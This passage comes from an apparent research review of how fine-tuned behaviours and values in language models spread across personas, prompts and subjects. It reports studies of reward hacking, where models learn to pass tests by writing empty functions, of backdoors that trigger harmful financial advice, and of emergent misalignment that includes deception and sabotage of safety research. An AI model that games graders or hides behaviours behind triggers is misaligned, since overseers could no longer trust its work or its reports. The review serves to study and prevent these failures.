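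The angles between vectors predict such side effects only imperfectly. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found that steering directions for the "Big Five" personality traits depend on one another in two models, and questioned whether developers can control the traits independently. But *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that making trait vectors exactly perpendicular hardly changed the models' behaviour. If overlap between the vectors caused the interference, removing it should have changed their behaviour more.

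### Many vectors fit the same behaviour

A successful steering test leaves open which vector is the "real" one for a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with a short argument. For small pushes, the change in a model's output is roughly

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where α is the steering strength and *J* is a matrix that describes how strongly the later layers respond to each direction. If there is some direction *u* that they ignore, so that *Ju* = 0, then *v* and *v* + *u* have the same effect. Any multiple of *u* will do, so infinitely many vectors fit the same results.

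The matrix depends on the prompt, so two vectors that have the same effect in one context can have different effects in another. For example, suppose the activations are three numbers, and adding a vector changes the output by twice the vector's first number plus its second. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) then both raise the output by 3, and no test in that context can distinguish them. If the later layers also subtract the third number in a second context, the first vector still raises the output by 3, but the other lowers it by 2.

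Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. They also extracted each vector by a second method. The two versions of each vector had similar effects on the trait scores, even though their cosine similarities ranged from only −0.54 to 0.32.

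However, two vectors can produce similar trait scores but different outputs. When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it shifted Qwen's next-token scores for formality by 40.9, compared with 43.7 for the steering vector alone. The two vectors had similar effects on formality but differed in much else, and those other differences could matter in a new context.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath changed the topic or genre of the prompts, but not the persona, the paired vectors mostly continued to have similar effects. The theoretical result means that success in the edit context can't guarantee success elsewhere, but it doesn't imply that vectors will usually fail.

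### Why the findings may disagree

| Study | Context varied | What was measured | Did the meaning hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* | Persona | Trait vectors, probes and steered behaviour | It shifted |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Conversation and role | Readings and yes/no answers on facts and ethics | It reversed on some topics |
| Xu and colleagues | Language | Choices between two actions, and ratings | Yes, with uneven gains |
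| Yu and colleagues | Kind of text | Readings of labelled posts, and moral judgements | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Opposing prompts | Written choices in scenarios | Yes, with an adjustable push |
| Han and colleagues | Language, format and task | Questionnaires, written answers and games | Mostly |

The results most likely differ because the studies changed different things. A translated dilemma or a Reddit post leaves the model in its usual role, whereas a persona prompt or a conversation about being a god gives it a different one. If a vector's meaning depends on the character the model is playing, both sets of results are correct. Opposing prompts are the main exception, and there the adjustable push makes up for some of the change.

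Model size may contribute to the difference. Most of the steering that worked across languages was done on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Lampinen and colleagues found the largest reversals at 27 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters but didn't vary the role.

The choice of layer could also matter. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers, while Han and colleagues' vectors worked best in the middle layers. A vector added before the personas diverge has a better chance of working for all of them. This can't explain everything, because the factuality readings were already reversed in layers just over a third of the way through Gemma.

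The result also depends on which questions researchers ask after changing the context. After the same conversation in the same model, Lampinen and colleagues' classifier looked stable on questions about general science but unreliable on questions about chakras. Researchers who tested a value vector under a villain persona, but only on choices the villain doesn't care about, could easily conclude that the vector had kept its meaning.

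## When does fine-tuning under one prompt carry over to other prompts?

A habit that developers reward under one persona prompt can spread to conversations without that prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT. The company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. One of the rewards in that training favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers containing those words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

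OpenAI investigated the habit after it grew stronger in GPT-5.4. At that point, the Nerdy prompt was used for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. Yet OpenAI found that during training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

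A habit can grow by the same proportion in two contexts but by far fewer percentage points in one of them. If it went from 1% to 10% of answers under the persona and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere, both rates would have grown tenfold, but only 1% of the percentage-point gain would have carried over. Users noticed the goblins because ChatGPT writes so many answers and because the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

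Part of that growth probably came through the training data. OpenAI reuses text written by its models as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since retired Nerdy, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to mention the creatures.

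### The persona hierarchy model

Zhao and colleagues propose the persona hierarchy model to explain why some learned behaviours spread and others stay in the context where they were trained. They suggest that the default assistant's persona influences the model in every context, and that a prompt asking for another character adds a local persona. Training changes the shared default persona if the training prompt elicits something close to it, so the behaviour spreads. If the prompt elicits something very different, training mostly changes the local persona and the behaviour stays in that context.

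This resembles version (a) of the toy model, in which utility is the sum of a shared term and a local term. The persona hierarchy model also predicts which of the two terms an edit will change.

They suspected a shared persona because, in their test with harmful requests, each model kept some of its default behaviour when prompted to do the opposite. The original Qwen3-4B still refused 23.9% of requests when prompted to accept them all, and the version trained to accept them still accepted 26.2% when prompted to refuse. This result fits the persona hierarchy model, but any theory in which contexts share weights would also predict some leakage of this kind. Both prompts also asked only for a one-word verdict, so a model could reply "ACCEPT" without writing a harmful answer.

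### Distance from the default

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the training prompt predicts how far a behaviour spreads. They chose four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, producing the 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant" and personas such as a merchant, a cyborg and an echo of extinct societies.

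Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from the default. They put 10,000 passages of web text after the prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. They call this average a persona vector, although it isn't a difference between two groups of responses, as the trait vectors in other studies are. The distance between a prompt *s* and the default *s*<sub>0</sub>, which has no added system prompt, is

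$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s),\, \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\Big]$$

where μ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the average at layer ℓ and *L* is a band of middle layers (11 to 19 of Qwen's 36, and 6 to 14 of Llama's 32).

Behaviours tended to be narrower when they were trained under prompts further from the default. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract says the opposite of the results in the body, that narrowness rises with *similarity* to the default.) The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation between prompts, and one of 0.59 for about a third. A developer could therefore use distance to guess which of two prompts will confine a behaviour better, but would often be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also treat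 distance as a guide to relative narrowness, not as an estimate of how far a behaviour will spread.

Shard theory can produce the same pattern. On this view, the shared default persona is just the set of shards that are active everywhere. Under the theory's formula for a single unit, the share of an edit that carries over is *x*<sub>edit</sub>·*x*<sub>test</sub> divided by *x*<sub>edit</sub>·*x*<sub>edit</sub>. Suppose the default activates only a common shard, (1, 0), while a persona activates that shard and a stronger one of its own, (1, 3). An edit made under the default carries over to the persona in full (1/1), but only 1/10 of an edit made under the persona carries back to the default. If the persona's own shard were weaker, as in (1, 1), half of the edit would carry back, and the persona would be closer to the default, with a cosine distance of 0.29 instead of 0.68.

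The measured distances are far too small to use directly in that formula. The "playful mentor" prompt is only 0.0221 from the default, so the formula would predict that about 96% of an edit carries back to the default, but goblins trained under that prompt hardly spread at all. Most of what the averaged activations share is probably unrelated to persona, so the order of the distances may be informative even though their size is not.

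### Which part of the prompt the behaviour depends on

Zhao and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the shared and local personas inside the models. They gave a fine-tuned model and the original the same input, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. If this made the trained behaviour rarer, the replaced activations were helping to produce it.

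They did this at the beginning of the prompt, which contains the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, and at the assistant header. The header is a short marker at the end of the prompt that prompts the model to start its answer, and it is the same in every context. Patching had the largest effect in the middle layers. In a model trained to cheat on coding tests under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the assistant header at layer 16 lowered the rate of cheating from 72% to 46%.

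Patching the beginning of the prompt removed more of the behaviour than patching the assistant header did when the behaviour was narrow, and less when it was broad. This was true for both goblins and cheating. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant header carries the default persona's influence and the system prompt carries the local persona's.

Almost any theory would predict the first half of this result, because a behaviour that appears under only one system prompt must depend on something about that prompt. The second half is more informative. It suggests that the assistant header might carry a broad behaviour, but it doesn't show that the header carries a persona. The header could equally carry a general habit of answering in a certain way. Zhao and colleagues also patched each model only under its own training prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how a behaviour carries over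 to another context.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

Correlations can't show whether the distance itself matters, so Zhao and colleagues changed it. In one experiment, they trained models first with no system prompt and then under another prompt. The first stage made the second stage's behaviour broader in every combination they tried. When both stages used goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

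That drop overstates the effect, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere.

| Rate of goblin mentions | Under the second stage's prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A fairer comparison counts only what the second stage added. When it followed the first stage, the second stage raised the rate by 32.6 points under its own prompt and by 21.6 points under the others, so about 66% of the gain carried over. Without the first stage, the rate under other prompts was 0.4%, so almost none of the gain carried over. Earlier training therefore made later training carry over much more, though the fall in narrowness overstates this effect.

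Combining different behaviours avoids this problem. After a first stage of training on goblins, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though the goblin examples taught the model nothing about agreeing with wrong answers. The first stage had also moved the later prompts closer to the default.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately changed how the model responded under a persona prompt. They recorded its responses to 8,000 passages of web text with no system prompt, then trained it to respond the same way under the persona prompt. Next, they trained the behaviours from the four-way comparison, except the reasoning task, under that persona prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine cases. The results for the playful mentor include versions in which the researchers matched its responses to those of other characters instead.

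| Playful mentor's responses matched to | Distance from the default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Matching the default removed 94% of the distance and made cheating spread completely. But mentions of goblins stayed mostly local, with narrowness only about ten points lower. How far a behaviour spreads evidently depends on the behaviour itself as well as on distance from the default. This may be because a shortcut in code is useful under all prompts, while a goblin is an odd thing to mention under most of them.

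These results may also have simpler explanations. A model that learns to answer under the playful prompt exactly as it would with no prompt has learned to ignore the prompt. Training it under that prompt is then much the same as training it with no prompt, so the effects will probably carry over to other prompts. Similarly, a first stage of training with no system prompt might weaken the model's response to system prompts in general. Both explanations predict the same results as the persona hierarchy model, but neither requires a shared persona.

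Zhao and colleagues' goblin results also differ from OpenAI's. Their playful mentor's prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Goblin mentions trained under the mentor's prompt did not spread to other prompts, but those trained under the Nerdy prompt spread in ChatGPT. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a far larger model, and its later models also learned from examples written by earlier ones. If those examples lacked the Nerdy prompt, they would have taught the default assistant about goblins directly, as the first stage of the two-stage experiment did.

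### Keeping a behaviour in its context

If changes to the default persona are what make a behaviour spread, holding the default in place during training should keep the behaviour local. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{edit}}, x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

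Here *x* is a user's message, *y* the answer the model should learn, *f*<sub>θ</sub> the model in training and *f*<sub>0</sub> a frozen copy of the original. The first term teaches the behaviour under the training prompt *s*<sub>edit</sub>. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It grows as the model's answers under the default prompt *s*<sub>0</sub> move away from the original model's. A version that needs less compute, called replay, has the original model write answers under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data.

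They tried this with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, because behaviours trained under it normally spread widely to other prompts. In Qwen, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. The penalty was least effective in Llama, where cheating on code fell from 87.1% to 24.5% under other prompts. Replay worked about as well as the penalty.

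This success doesn't fit well with the idea that carry-over stops at the boundary between personas. "You are a helpful assistant" and an empty system prompt describe almost the same character, and in Gemma, adding that sentence barely changed the model's preferences. The penalty still separated the two prompts, so the model must have learned to use the sentence itself as a cue.

Zhao and colleagues also used the penalty to build backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained Llama on risky financial advice after triggers such as "The session number is 849172", then measured harmful answers to general questions. Without the penalty, the model gave such answers 57.1% of the time with the trigger and 48.8% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. A developer who edits a goal this way could therefore tie the edit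 to an arbitrary string of digits, and the edit would be lost without that string.

For reinforcement learning, the penalty runs in the opposite direction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{edit}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x, y)\,\|\,f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x, y)\big)\Big]$$

The model in training now writes the answers used to compute the penalty, which makes the penalty more sensitive to behaviour that the original model almost never showed. Suppose the model in training uses an exploit in half of its answers, and the original used it in 1%. If we consider only whether each answer uses the exploit, the first version of the divergence is 0.64 and the reversed version is 1.61. If the original used the exploit in 0.01% of answers, the first version hardly changes, at 0.69, but the reversed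 version rises to 3.91.

Zhao and colleagues used this version in an experiment with a grader that the model could trick. The grader called run_tests() and gave full marks if the function ran without an error, even if the model had written the function itself and left it empty. In each of 200 updates, Qwen3-4B wrote 16 answers per problem under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. The algorithm made answers that scored well more likely. The penalty, with a weight *w* of 0.05, kept the model's answers under the default prompt close to the original model's.

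| Method | Correct solutions, training prompt | Correct solutions, prompt forbidding cheating | Cheating, range over four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 44.9% | 0–0.2% |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 53.6% of its answers even under the prompt that forbade cheating. The persona-preserving penalty nearly eliminated the cheating. An ordinary KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt, did too, but it also prevented most of the improvement in correct solutions. Models trained with the persona-preserving penalty scored 3 to 5 points higher on correct solutions than those trained with the KL penalty across the four prompts, with three training runs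 per method and a fair amount of variation between runs.

The penalty stopped the cheating even under the training prompt, whereas it had only confined the goblins to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If the penalty makes the exploit rare early on, the model seldom tries it and never gets the reward. Worked examples, by contrast, teach the behaviour whether or not the model would have tried it.

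Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied an ordinary KL penalty while training models on bad advice and insecure code. The penalty prevented broad harmful behaviour, but it also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour in the data and slowed learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required unusual answers. This suggests that a KL penalty interferes with learning when it is applied to the same examples that teach the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of that conflict by applying their penalty under a different prompt.

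Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that misalignment held back by a KL penalty spreads after a small amount of further training without the penalty. Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't test whether their penalty has the same weakness. This matters because companies often fine-tune a model again after its developer has finished training it.

### Persona or wording?

The distance measure may reflect a prompt's wording as well as its persona. One prompt on the list, a string of random tokens in several languages, describes nobody but still has a "persona vector" and a distance from the default. Wording can also change the effects of training for reasons unrelated to character. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) compared 21 training prompts across 120 sequences of tasks and found that some prompts improved results both on the task the model was learning and on unseen tasks. That study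 measured performance, not preferences or habits.

The backdoor experiment offers some evidence that persona matters separately. Without the penalty, the narrowness of the harmful behaviour was 8.2 points when the trigger was a number string, 11.4 for a random code and 20.5 for a date, but 39.3 when the trigger told the model that it was a homunculus, a creature made by alchemy. All four triggers are unusual, and the one that described a character confined the behaviour best. But only one trigger described a persona, so its particular wording could be responsible.

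Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary the character but keep the prompt the same. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model than those in Zhao and colleagues' study, on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of the stories, a helpful character started talking about bees whenever someone said not to do something, and in the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows. Other versions were trained with the animals swapped. Afterwards, the default assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of ordinary chats and the dismissive character's in about 10%.

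Small resemblances also affected how often the assistant adopted a character's habit. In another experiment, on GPT-4.1, the characters differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant adopted the habit of characters from places like Yale in 49.6% of conversations, but the habit of characters from less selective universities in only 21.7%. So two sets of training examples can have nearly identical wording and still differ in how often the habit carries over, depending on who the character seems to be. A developer reading the examples would have had little reason to expect this.

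These results support the idea that similarity to the default matters, but they count somewhat against a hierarchy. When the researchers added a system prompt that made Kimi dismissive, it mostly produced the dismissive character's habit instead of the helpful one's. Another character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and used lists, and its habit tended to become more common as the system prompt asked for more of those features. Each persona seems to take up habits from the characters it resembles, and the default assistant may be just one of many such personas. A defender of the hierarchy can answer that the two habits competed for the same trigger, so the local persona could shape the reply even if the shared one was still present.

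Zhao and colleagues' grids could help decide between the two views. Under the persona hierarchy model, the distance between the training prompt and the default should predict how often a behaviour appears under each of the other prompts. If carry-over depends on resemblance instead, the distance between the training prompt and each test prompt should predict it better. That comparison would also test shard theory, since it uses an overlap measured before the edit.

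So far, the evidence for the persona hierarchy model comes from one paper, published in October 2026, and no independent team seems to have repeated its experiments. The two language models it tested have 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues also note that they studied only fixed system prompts, whereas a persona can emerge over a long conversation or from a document that the user supplies.

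### From habits to preferences

None of the four behaviours in the 120 models is a preference, meaning a choice between options. A model can mention goblins constantly without choosing tasks about goblins, and a shorter chain of reasoning is weak evidence of what the model favours. The persona hierarchy model may also hold for preferences, but the evidence on preferences comes from studies with other aims.

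For another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, researchers wrote 4,000 stories in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and about emotional problems. The helper never states a preference, but body language implies that the helper likes one kind of work and dislikes the other. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It picked the spreadsheet task 66% of the time when the characters had seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% when they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. A preference therefore carried over from narration about people to the assistant's own choices, which is a larger change of format than swapping one system prompt for another. The researchers did not repeat the choices under other personas.

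Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing preferences across prompts in *Open Character Training*. They trained eleven characters, such as sarcastic, loving and covertly malicious, into three small open-weight models. A larger model answered questions with a description of the character in its system prompt, and the smaller model learned, without seeing the description, to prefer those answers to its own. In the persona hierarchy model's terms, this trains the default persona directly.

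Maiya and colleagues tested what training had changed by using a system prompt that offered two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge model inferred the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated a score for each of about 150 traits. Training raised the scores of the traits the researchers wanted and lowered those of opposing traits. The scores also spread out, which means the models had developed stronger preferences among traits. The three models' rankings became more similar, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it.

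Maiya and colleagues report that their trained characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created by a system prompt or by steering. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found something similar at a larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model resisted harmful prompts better than one trained for just as long on ordinary data, but could still be prompted towards beneficial behaviour. They say further work is needed to find out where the resistance comes from.

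The persona hierarchy model would predict both results for training that changes the default assistant, but neither study trained the same preference under a distant persona for comparison. In the invented model, this would mean lowering the utility of the scathing review in two separate edits, one as the default assistant and one as the cynic. If preferences behave like the habits Zhao and colleagues studied, the assistant's edit should also weaken the cynic's preference for the review, while the cynic's edit should barely change the assistant's choices.

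## Does a value trained on one subject or task reach others?

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on subjects that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. The best-known example is from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

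Jagadeesh and colleagues list harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research among the effects that this and similar studies found. In their own experiment, they fine-tuned a model on inaccurate and unsafe medical answers. Its scores fell by an average of 0.33 on two health tests and 0.36 on three tests unrelated to health, which covered general misalignment, questions about alignment, and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The harm clearly spread beyond medicine, but because the tests have different scales, these figures don't show that it was greater there.

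The persona selection model predicts that bad behaviour will spread in this way, but not how much will spread to each subject.

### A straight line between subjects

Mukherjee and colleagues found that trained behaviours spread to other subjects in a fairly regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, either to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. The unsafe training answers were about either medicine or extreme sports. One told a beginner skateboarder to start with large flights of stairs and leave off the protective gear. The sycophantic training answers agreed with mistaken beliefs that users stated about law or medicine. The researchers then also tested for unsafe advice on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life, and for sycophancy on finance, security and sport.

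The paper calls each behaviour a "persona", meaning a pattern in the model's answers. Its test prompts were ordinary questions that didn't ask the model to play a character.

Each model went through many training runs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, ranged from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup>, so the behaviour was weak after some runs and strong after others. A judge model sorted the answers into those that showed the behaviour, those that didn't and those that made no sense. The researchers left out any test in which a quarter or more of the answers made no sense.

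They compared the rates in two subjects on the probit scale, which turns a rate *p* into Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the rates in the trained subject and another subject lie close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The intercept α is the other subject's probit-transformed rate when the trained subject's rate is 50%. The slope β measures transfer as the rise in the other subject's transformed rate for each one-unit rise in the trained subject's transformed rate. If the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.6, training that raises unsafe medical advice from 16% to 84% of answers would raise unsafe advice on home repairs from about 14% to 54%.

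The researchers fitted one line for each pair of subjects, pooling all five models. In their main results, which cover ten pairs for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy, every line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates (R² ≥ 0.9). One of the five models, Falcon Mamba, doesn't use the transformer design behind most language models, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on a particular architecture.

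But a high R² is easier to reach when the training runs range from almost no learning to strong learning, because two rates that rise together over such a range will lie fairly close to a line. A stricter test fits the line to four models and uses it to predict the rates of the fifth. On this test, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

Some of the differences between models were large. When the researchers trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo 3 7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. A developer could use the lines from other models to make a rough forecast for a new model, but would still need to test it on the subjects that matter.

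The usual training settings reduce unsafe advice on other subjects mainly by teaching the model less of it on the trained subject, a drawback they share with Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty. In Qwen2.5 14B, the line's slope for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13, both between LoRA and full fine-tuning and between different strengths of weight decay, which discourages large weights.

### Training only some of the layers

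The slope does depend on which layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only three consecutive layers. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the pooled slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

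Training only the first layers can spread the behaviour more than training the whole model. In OLMo 3 7B, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 for training the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the slope from medicine to cybersecurity was about 0.77 for both the first three layers and the whole model.

A lower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Suppose the lines with slopes of 0.63 and 0.37 both had an intercept of −0.5. If the model gave unsafe advice 90% of the time in the trained subject, it would do so in the other subject 62% of the time on the steeper line and 49% on the flatter one. If it gave unsafe advice 10% of the time in the trained subject, those rates would be 10% and 16%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore claim an advantage for the later layers only when the trained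 behaviour is strong.

Whichever layers were trained, sycophancy was about as common in the other subjects as in the trained one. This may be because agreeing with a user takes much the same form in every subject, whereas unsafe advice about cooking differs in content from unsafe advice about medicine. A method that confines one behaviour to the subject it was trained on may fail to confine another.

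Nobody has yet explained why depth matters for unsafe advice. The early and middle layers may contain general representations of harm that all subjects use. If so, steering at different depths might show a similar decline in slope. The researchers tested this in Qwen2.5 14B with vectors from a version they had trained on bad medical advice. Steering produced the most unsafe advice in the middle layers, and the slope neither rose nor fell consistently with depth.

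This is weak evidence against a common cause, because steering at the early and late layers often produced so little unsafe advice that the slopes there were unreliable. The experiment also covered only one model and one behaviour. But it shows that a developer can't find the best layers to train just by picking those where steering has the largest effect.

### Training towards a citizens' assembly

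These experiments measured harmful or flattering answers, while Mazeika and colleagues edited preferences directly. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to choose between outcomes as an assembly of American citizens might. For each question, a larger Llama model voted as each of six simulated citizens. The citizens' ages, occupations, incomes and other details came from census data, but the researchers randomly made each one a Democrat or a Republican.

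The training made the smaller model's choices match the split in the votes. For a question *q* about outcomes *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub>, with a share *p* of the votes for *o*<sub>1</sub>, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-p\log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\big]$$

where *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If four of the six citizens vote for *o*<sub>1</sub>, the loss is lowest when the model picks it two-thirds of the time. A further term kept the model's activations on general text close to those of the original, to preserve its other abilities.

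On questions left out of the training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is little evidence for the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that the edit generalises to new scenarios. They built 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes, then put 80% of the questions in the training set and the rest in the test set, without splitting up the outcomes themselves. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly paired familiar outcomes in new ways.

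For the invented model, this would mean training on choices between the wedding toast and the spreadsheet, and between the spreadsheet and the scathing review, then testing the choice between the toast and the review. A model that had learned one utility for each outcome would pass. The result therefore shows that the edit produced a consistent ranking and not just memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the ranking extends to outcomes the model never saw in training.

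Mazeika and colleagues ran two other checks on the edited model. They plotted its preferences among American policies and found less political bias. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and counted how often the model named the option to which it gave the highest utility. It did so 36.6% of the time before the edit and 30.0% after.

They describe the model's use of its utilities as mostly preserved. But they tested the edited model in only one other format, open questions, and its answers there matched its forced choices less often than before the edit. The edit may have changed the forced choices more than the answers to open questions, or it may have just made the model less consistent.

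The paper didn't test the edited model under any persona. Its checks with other languages, other phrasings and long software logs used unedited versions of GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the edit persists under such changes.

### Which values move together

The citizens' assembly changed hundreds of preferences at once. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) built a matrix showing how training a single value affects others. They used 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns.

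They found enough preference data to train 49 of these values separately, with 4,000 pairs of answers for each. The matrix therefore has 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the affected ones. They built it for four open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic conversations.

For the tests, they had a model write scenarios in which two values call for different actions. A judge model then scored how far each response followed each value. If *a* is the average score for value *v*<sub>2</sub> before training on value *v*<sub>1</sub>, and *a*′ is the average score afterwards, the entry in the matrix is

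$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Each entry is the change in a score divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If training on honest feedback raised the score for respecting the user's approach from 0.6 to 0.8, the entry would be 0.5, because the score rose half the distance to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3, half the distance to 0, would give −0.5. Because the values conflict in these scenarios, a gain for one will often mean a loss for another.

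Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix before any of this training. They measured how similar each pair of values was and checked whether training on one had a more positive effect on the other when the similarity was higher. Similarity between written definitions barely predicted the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. One such method extracts a vector for each value, the same way earlier studies extracted trait vectors, and compares the vectors.

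A developer therefore can't tell from the definitions of two values whether training one will affect the other. Activations predict this better, but a rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. These methods can't eliminate all of the remaining error, because they rely on similarity, which is the same in both directions, while the effects of training can differ by direction. For example, training on honesty might strengthen caution more than training on caution strengthens honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this asymmetry limits any such method to a correlation of about 0.89.

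This is the kind of evidence required to test shard theory, because the researchers measured the overlap in activations before training and used it to predict how far an edit would reach. The persona selection model can explain the result equally well if the same sort of character tends to hold values with similar activations. The similarities between values were also consistent across models and training methods (average correlation 0.84), so a map of related values from one model may be useful for another.

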